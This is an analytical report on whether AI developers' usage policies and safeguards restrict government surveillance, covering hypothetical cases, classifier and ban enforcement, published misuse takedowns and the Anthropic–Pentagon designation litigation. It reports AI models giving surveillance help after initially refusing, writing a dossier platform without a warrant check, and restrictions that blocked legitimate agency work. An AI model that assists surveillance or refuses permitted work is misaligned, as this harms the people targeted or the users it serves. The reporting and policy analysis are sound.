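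Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic "told the Pentagon that it was willing" to let the NSA use Claude on FISA material. The report describes an offer made during negotiations that later failed, not a term of a signed contract. Neither Amodei's statement nor the usage policy mentions FISA. The offer is consistent with Amodei's support for lawful foreign intelligence, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have attached conditions, such as a ban on searching for Americans.

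Restore the Fourth, a civil liberties group, correctly points out that FISA material includes the messages of a great many Americans, and objects that the offer would therefore have allowed much of what people understand by mass surveillance. It goes too far in suggesting that analysts could prompt a model without logging or justifying their prompts, because a request like the one in case 5 would probably count as a query. The group also concludes that OpenAI had agreed in principle to let its tools process the Section 702 database, but this is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the NSA that OpenAI announced on 2 March.

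Its proposed remedy is more persuasive. Congress would treat each time a model takes in an American's communications as a query, with its own reporting and warrant requirements. This would prevent an agency from having a model label everyone in advance. The agency would also need a reason before a model could translate or index a message, which may be impractical.

### The five cases

The table applies the texts to the five cases. The Anthropic column assumes that the agency has no contract that relaxes the usage policy.

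| Case | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Police compel location records | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2. Military agency looks for protesters in purchased data | Forbidden | Forbidden without approval, unclear with it | Probably forbidden |
| 3. Agency flags people in merged records | Forbidden for police purposes, allowed with conditions for benefits | Forbidden without approval, unclear with it | Not covered, unless the agency is part of the Defense Department |
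| 4. Agency infers politics from public posts | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without approval, unclear with it | Unclear |
| 5. Analyst looks for organisers in Section 702 messages | Forbidden | Forbidden without approval, unclear with it | Forbidden for the NSA without a new agreement, not covered for the FBI |

In case 1 the police demand the records without using a model, so the law provides all the protection. If they then gave the records to Claude to follow the suspects' movements, they would break Anthropic's policy even with a valid warrant, because the policy prohibits "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". This is one of several places where the policy forbids conduct that the law plainly allows.

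The prohibitions add the most in case 2, where the law is unsettled and hard to enforce. Anthropic's policy clearly covers the request, and OpenAI's contract probably does too. If the Defense Intelligence Agency were the buyer, OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies might rule out the request without anyone having to interpret "deliberate".

Case 3 depends on why the agency wants the flags. Anthropic allows Claude to recommend who qualifies for a benefit if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the people affected learn that AI was involved. It forbids suggestions about whom to investigate or arrest. The Privacy Act's matching rules do almost the opposite, protecting people whose benefits are at stake but generally not those an agency wants to investigate or deport. On immigration, Anthropic's policy permits recommendations about a person's status, with human review, but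 not about whom to detain. A list of people who are probably deportable could be used for either purpose.

In case 4, OpenAI's standard policy is clearer than Anthropic's. It bans inferring sensitive attributes, which presumably include political opinions. Anthropic's specific ban on inferring political opinions applies only to biometric data, so an objection to case 4 would have to rely on its rule against monitoring people's online activities. That rule fits an agency that follows particular accounts better than one that reads a million people's posts once. It is even less clear whether OpenAI's Pentagon contract covers case 4, because public posts are neither private nor commercially acquired, unless the military gets them from a vendor. Even an ambiguous prohibition adds some protection, because the law offers little here.

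Case 5 shows the largest gap between a published policy and what a company might accept. Anthropic's public rules forbid the request, but its reported offer to the Pentagon might have allowed it. The private texts also lack the procedures that Section 702 imposes on queries, such as a written factual justification, so an agency that followed only the developer's rules would have to document less than it does now.

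OpenAI's Pentagon contract also protects fewer people than the Constitution does. The Fourth Amendment generally covers foreigners who live in the United States, including students and workers on visas. The contract's two added sentences mention only US persons and nationals, so they would not stop the military from using the model to track a foreign student in Ohio.

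## How a prohibition is enforced

A developer can enforce its surveillance rules only if it learns that a customer has broken them, and only with whatever control it still has over the model. Both its knowledge and its control depend on where the model runs. An agency that uses the public version of ChatGPT leaves a record on OpenAI's servers, while one that uses Claude on a classified network may leave none that Anthropic can read.

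### From refusal to ban

Developers train their models to decline certain requests, so if the agency in case 2 asks who attended a protest, the model may refuse. A refusal takes effect before any harm is done and needs no staff. It also works on any network, because the training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But the model can base that decision only on the conversation and whatever files or instructions the customer supplies.

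Classifiers are separate programs that check conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude that each look for one kind of violation during a conversation. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens without costing too much or blocking legitimate work, which limits how sensitive Anthropic can make them.

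Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Ten thousand requests about members of the same mosque suggest surveillance, even if each one, such as a request to translate a forum post, reveals little by itself. To find such patterns, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together. Anthropic says it uses this method to monitor Claude's control of computers and possible cyberattacks, but does not mention using it to detect surveillance. Its staff also investigate suspicious accounts and can warn users or close their accounts.

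Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they don't measure how much surveillance the company stops.

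### What ChatGPT did with plain requests

The best public test of refusals in this area is *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026), from Simon Fraser University in Canada. In tests that ended in May, researchers gave ChatGPT's free web version 55 plainly worded requests, ranging from planning a camera network to profiling a person from public information. They read every answer and judged that 33 (60%) gave substantive guidance.

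Some answers were partial refusals. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify dissidents, but then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media to find organisers.

The 60% figure applies only to those 55 requests and isn't ChatGPT's general rate of compliance. Nobody has a complete list of surveillance requests from which to draw a random sample. The researchers wanted to find out what harmful answers look like, not how common they are. They wrote their requests to cover seven categories of risk, tried early versions on ChatGPT, and adjusted them in response to its answers.

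The figure depends on the mix of requests. ChatGPT gave guidance on six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, but on only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship. Without those 11, the rate would have been 66%. Some of the other requests could be legitimate, since cities do plan camera networks. The researchers sent each request only once, to a model whose exact version OpenAI doesn't disclose. A government customer might get a different model with different safeguards.

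Although the 33 answers are not a representative set, they show that the safeguard can fail. One gave specifications for hiding microphones throughout an apartment, which would break OpenAI's policy on almost any reading.

### When a forbidden request looks ordinary

Hidden microphones are an easy case for a model to recognise. Much government surveillance would involve requests that look like office work.

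Suppose an official in case 3 uploads 200 immigration files and asks for a summary of each person's address, relatives, employer and affiliations. The official might be a caseworker with a backlog of residence applications or an officer choosing whom to detain. Anthropic's policy allows the caseworker's use, with human review, and forbids the officer's, even though the files, the request and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

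The difference lies in facts outside the conversation, such as how the agency got the files, why it chose these people, and what it will do with the summaries. The model could ask about these facts, but it couldn't verify the answers, and neither could a classifier or an employee who reads the exchange later. If the developer blocked every such request, it would block the caseworkers as well as the officers.

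A longer record of requests helps somewhat. If someone using the same account later asks for the home addresses of everyone whose summary mentions a protest, the purpose becomes clearer, but only if the developer has kept the earlier requests.

### What the developer can see

How much a developer can see varies with the way the customer gets the model:

| Deployment | What the developer can see | What it can do about a breach |
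|---|---|---|
| Public service | Stored prompts and answers, and account details | Block answers, ban the account |
| Commercial cloud | Anything from full logs to classifier results alone | Block answers, suspend the customer |
| Classified network, as Anthropic describes it | Nothing once the model is deployed | End the contract |
| Classified cloud, as OpenAI describes it | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff can observe | Update the classifiers, end the contract |
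| Contractor's product | Depends on where the product runs and what the contractor shares | Act against the contractor |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Nothing | Almost nothing |

Anthropic stores users' prompts and Claude's answers on its consumer plans. Business customers can often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer generally doesn't store either. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for these customers, so it may know that a classifier flagged a request but not have the text to examine.

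In June 2026 Anthropic began to limit this option for its most capable models, including for customers who reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It wanted to keep data for 30 days, and said it needed the data to catch "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business. In August OpenAI previewed a safety system for business customers that would work without retention.

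Anthropic then developed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors activity data kept in a cloud account that the customer controls. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that the customer's own people will carry out any human review of flagged cases. Customers can also choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

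That arrangement works for a bank worried about a hacked account, because the bank wants to catch the intruder. It would work poorly for surveillance rules, because if an agency's leaders had ordered a forbidden analysis, the reviewer would work for them.

A ban is even harder to enforce on classified networks. In an April court filing, Anthropic said it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reports that the company was trying to rebut the government's claim that it was a security risk, so it had an interest in playing down its control. But if the statement is accurate, Anthropic can't detect a breach of its surveillance ban on those networks. The only remaining safeguard would be Claude's own refusals, if the version supplied to the military kept them.

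OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment is different because it runs the safety stack itself, on a cloud service, and can update the classifiers. It also says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon, and that these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits. OpenAI made these claims while answering critics of the deal, so it had an interest in stressing its control.

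OpenAI has not explained whether its staff can read individual classified prompts, how long any logs last, or what happens if a classifier blocks something the department considers lawful. A cleared employee who noticed a breach could discuss it only with colleagues who had the right clearance. Even the Justice Department's auditors, who had legal authority to inspect the FBI's searches, missed those that the bureau's software had not recorded.

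A contractor can add another layer between developer and user. Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir, under a partnership that Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced in 2024. Hussain cites reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, has included a language model that searches and summarises intelligence reports. In products like this, an analyst may click a button and the contractor's software writes the prompt, so even a developer with full logs might not know who asked or why. The developer's agreement may also be with the contractor alone. If the developer cut off the contractor over one agency's conduct, every other agency that used the product would lose the model too.

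### The surveillance Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the most detailed public evidence of a developer enforcing a surveillance ban. It describes operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026, most of which it linked to governments or their contractors. The main cases were these:

| Who used Claude | What they used it for | How Claude or its safeguards responded |
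|---|---|---|
| S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics | No refusals reported |
| An operator aligned with the Chinese government | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and recruiting informants | Claude declined covert interrogation and the mass creation of fake personas |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Writing dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | No refusals reported |
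| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | Writing daily reports on dissidents and naming ten private citizens for "control" | Claude refused one user at first but later complied, and helped another over many sessions |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Scoring news and posts for political sensitivity | No refusals reported |
| Two Iranian security units | Building tools to unmask users, and choosing 39 opposition accounts from 155,216 tweets | Claude refused explicit profiling but helped with much of the software |
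| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Building a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | No refusals reported |

Anthropic described three further cases involving Iranian users. The users profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora in one case, worked on a system that combined licence plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers in another, and built malware aimed at Iranians in the third.

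Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but often after their users had done a lot of work with them. The Chinese religious affairs desk was producing thousands of investigations a month, a job that had once taken many teams of analysts. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the cases linked to Chinese police and state security.

The S2T case helps to interpret Anthropic's policy because it is very close to case 4, which the policy's wording doesn't clearly cover. The vendor gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, social group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic treated the work as prohibited profiling, although the account had also been creating fake personas, which broke a separate rule.

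In the Mali case, the consultant used Claude to write the software and had it leave out a warrant check from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The finished platform runs on Mali's own computers with a different, locally installed model, so closing the account stopped further development but did not affect the platform. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said other users had also moved to open-source models when Anthropic's enforcement caused them too much trouble (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

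Anthropic doesn't explain what first led it to any of the surveillance cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company finds misuse in general terms, listing detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The September report is more specific about some other kinds of misuse, and attributes the discovery of one influence campaign in Kenya, for example, to a tip from OpenAI. Without the same information about the surveillance cases, nobody outside the company can tell whether its classifiers found these users or somebody else reported them.

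### OpenAI's bans

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had worked on a tool for monitoring social media. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users described the tool as a way to find calls for protests about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. They wrote in Chinese and kept to Chinese business hours, which helped OpenAI work out where they were. The company didn't disclose what first drew its attention to the accounts.

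The users had ChatGPT correct the tool's code and write sales material. The code mostly used Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI could not tell whether or where anyone had run the code. Meta's licence for Llama has its own rules on acceptable use, but Meta cannot see a copy running on someone else's computer.

In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described further bans. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. Another asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were traveling. This resembles the merging of records in case 3, but ChatGPT helped only with the proposal and never handled the records. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built the system. The company called its findings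 a "limited snapshot", drawn from individuals' use of ChatGPT.

### How Microsoft came to cut off an Israeli unit

Microsoft provides the clearest example of a technology company enforcing a surveillance rule against a friendly government, though it was journalists who discovered the violation. In May 2025, after reviewing documents, interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

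On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

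Smith emphasised in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had never looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

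Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the country within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to Guardian reporting relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

The case shows that a company can withdraw particular services without ending the whole relationship, since Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It also shows how much enforcement can depend on leaks. Similar leaks are less likely from a classified American programme, where sources would risk prosecution. Microsoft has since promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

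### No published case involves a US agency

None of the users in these cases was a US agency, but some of the targets were Americans. In one case, an Iranian user tried to compile information on Israeli and US citizens.

This could mean that American agencies follow the rules, but there are other explanations. Their most sensitive work takes place on networks that developers may be unable to monitor. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable cases rather than typical misuse. Anthropic risks little by publishing a case about Iran, but if it accused a US agency, it could lose a customer and reveal classified work.

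Foreign users are also easier to remove. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Iran, so an official there breaks its rules just by having an account. A US agency is a legitimate customer, so the developer would have to show that the agency had used the model for a forbidden purpose.

### What a contract lets the developer do

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach by the Pentagon is to end the contract. This deters the department only if losing the model would be a problem for it, which is less likely when several competitors supply models to the same networks. Ending the contract also doesn't erase any list of protesters the model has already produced.

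A lawsuit would probably achieve little more. Companies generally have to bring contract claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually can't order an agency to stop what it is doing. A developer would struggle to show that it had lost money because an agency used its model to identify protesters. Standard federal procurement terms also require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, though agreements for AI may be written differently.

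The protesters are the ones injured, but they aren't parties to the contract. American law lets outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and courts rarely find that intent in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), public clinics sued drug companies for charging more than their agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court rejected the suit, even though the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. It reasoned that the agreements merely restated duties that Congress imposed by statute and left to the government to enforce.

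Much of OpenAI's surveillance clause also refers to existing law, so someone the military had tracked would face a similar objection. That person would first have to learn of both the tracking and the contract's terms. A criminal defendant could not have evidence excluded on the ground that officers broke a software company's rules, since judges exclude evidence for violations of the Constitution or certain statutes.

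Because legal remedies are so weak, a developer's most useful power is to block requests as they arrive. OpenAI has kept that power at the Pentagon, if its description of the safety stack is right. Anthropic says it can't intervene after deployment, so it would depend on Claude to refuse.

### The records that enforcement creates

To catch forbidden surveillance, a developer has to watch its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) traces how a private conversation can become evidence. A company stores the conversation, software flags it and an employee reads it. The company may then report it to the police, who can pass it to prosecutors.

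In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. Not reporting a user also carries a risk. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

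Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. No company disclosed which specific facts would lead it to report a user, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. These reporting decisions concern threats of violence, but software that flags conversations about weapons could also flag conversations about other subjects.

The government can also demand records that a company would prefer not to share. Anthropic notes that a search warrant can compel it to produce a user's prompts and Claude's answers. It reported no ordinary government requests for user data in the first half of 2025. In national security cases, the government can obtain the content of conversations under FISA. It can also use National Security Letters, which need no judge's approval, to get limited information about who a user is. For 2024, Anthropic reported receiving between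 0 and 99 such letters, orders and directives, so it may have received none. It publishes these figures after a one-year delay.

Demand for such records is likely to grow as more people confide in chatbots. A journalist might ask Claude to organise notes from a confidential source, and an activist might use it to plan a march. If Anthropic stores those conversations to enforce its rules, investigators with a valid order can obtain them. The 30 days of data that would help Anthropic catch an agency profiling protesters could also contain the protesters' own plans. Zero data retention would leave investigators with far less to demand, but it would also make it much harder for Anthropic to check for violations.

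## What happened when the government rejected a developer's limit

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans applied to the Pentagon for about two years before the department demanded its removal. The dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can maintain a limit under pressure from the customer bound by it.

### The contract and the demand

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

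The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them.

The department did not treat the bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

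That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Before the dispute became public, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering that every contract through which the department buys AI include "any lawful use" wording.

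Anthropic and the department were still exchanging draft wording by email when Hegseth set a deadline:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
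- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate statutes. The next morning, Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
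- **5 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and filed a separate challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the department keep a company's products out of sensitive computer systems, even when another contractor supplies them. Trump's order went much further, and within days civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security moved to cut off Claude.

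### Each side's case

Hegseth argued that the department needed "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. As an example, Michael said in court declarations that Anthropic had offered at a December 2025 meeting to allow exceptions to one of its bans if the department called for permission in real time. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

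Press reports in the court record linked the second incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, a commander who depends on a tool has good reason to want such questions settled beforehand.

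Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate version of the argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic said that its bans reflected what Claude could safely do and that it was not trying to second-guess the military. Amodei argued that surveillance law lags behind AI, and he warned the department that Claude might collect more information about US persons than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the government could simply have stopped buying a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic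 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses covered both weapons and surveillance, but its concern about reliability is more persuasive for weapons. If a model refuses an instruction during a battle, people could die, whereas an analyst who can't use Claude to sort through Americans' location data usually has time to find another tool.

### The California ruling

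Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

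The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and Lin held that it had failed to do so. The department had worked under the restrictions for two years, and nobody there had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. Michael's optimistic email was also hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, which called the company an unacceptable threat.

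Lin found little evidence of a security risk either. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't control a deployed model, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and its only remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

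She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she left the department free to choose another supplier. So even a complete victory would have protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon but would not have made the Pentagon accept the company's surveillance ban.

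### The appeals court ruling

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation made under the second statute by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use, among other harms. The majority held that this covers a company with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

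The opinion noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such incident, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Some prompts failed, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That is some evidence that a model's restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, but not evidence of sabotage.

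On classified networks, a developer that wants to enforce a surveillance ban may have to rely on the model's refusals, but the majority treated the developer's ability to shape the model as part of the risk. Under that reasoning, a more effective safeguard could make the developer look more dangerous to the department.

However, technical control alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. If OpenAI's safety stack at the Pentagon works as the company describes, OpenAI has more power to block a request than Anthropic had. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause.

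The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

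Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a national security threat. Because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, she did not address the free speech question.

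### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and a designation under a procurement law from 2010 | A designation under a procurement law from 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
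| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The statutes' different wording explains most of the conflict over them. One covers adversaries and the other covers any person, so Anthropic can fall under the second without falling under the first. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin could not have set aside the designation made under it.

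On free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive, although both designations date from the same week and rest largely on Michael's memo. The wording doesn't explain this disagreement. Part of the reason may be that Lin put the burden on the government once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial factor. She was also judging a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which is harder to explain as a response to a refused contract term.

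Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while other agencies remain free to use it. Government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's broadest threat during the California case. They told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The 2018 law could support a government-wide ban, but according to Lawfare, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence would also have to issue exclusion orders, after giving Anthropic 30 days' notice.

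Neither result is final. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

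### What the dispute cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

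Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic made these estimates while seeking a court order, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the harm. But the estimates show why a developer that could afford to lose a contract over a surveillance ban might still give up the ban when threatened with wider losses.

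The D.C. Circuit saw the stakes differently and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

The disruption to the Pentagon is harder to measure. It had to replace a model that its own secretary had praised, retrain staff and test alternatives. It also retained some interest in Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the NSA had begun deploying it. If so, the Defense Department's main surveillance agency was using a product from a company the department had declared a security risk. It is unclear what restrictions on surveillance,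 if any, came with the model.

### Other suppliers and their terms

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI had begun negotiating its own agreement before Anthropic's deadline passed. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

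Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own model out of surveillance it objected to, but could not stop the Pentagon from using another model for the same work. If the military agency in case 2 wanted to find out who attended protests, losing Claude would delay it until it had installed and tested a replacement. After that, the only private limits would be those in the replacement's contract.

A developer has more influence when its model is clearly better than the alternatives. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that such an advantage can outweigh even a bitter dispute. Several developers insisting on the same ban would also have more influence than one, but the Pentagon could still turn to open-weight models.

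Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, had a similar result, though the pressure came from Google's own employees. After thousands of them protested, Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon did not try to punish Google and continued the programme with other contractors. Because the pledges were voluntary, Google was free to remove them, and it did so in February 2025 without a public ultimatum like the one Anthropic received.

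The dispute's effect on other developers has been mixed. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's March wording on commercially acquired data while it was punishing Anthropic, which suggests that it did not object to every written limit on surveillance. But criticism of OpenAI probably did more to bring about the change in wording than Anthropic's bargaining position did. It is unclear from the phrase "lawful operational use" whether any of the other companies' contracts contain similar restrictions.

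The threat of designation could discourage developers from asking for such terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain what counts as a risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities.

Congress could reduce the threat. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing before Lin, describes language in a defence bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms. Such a law would make it safer for companies to refuse, but the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

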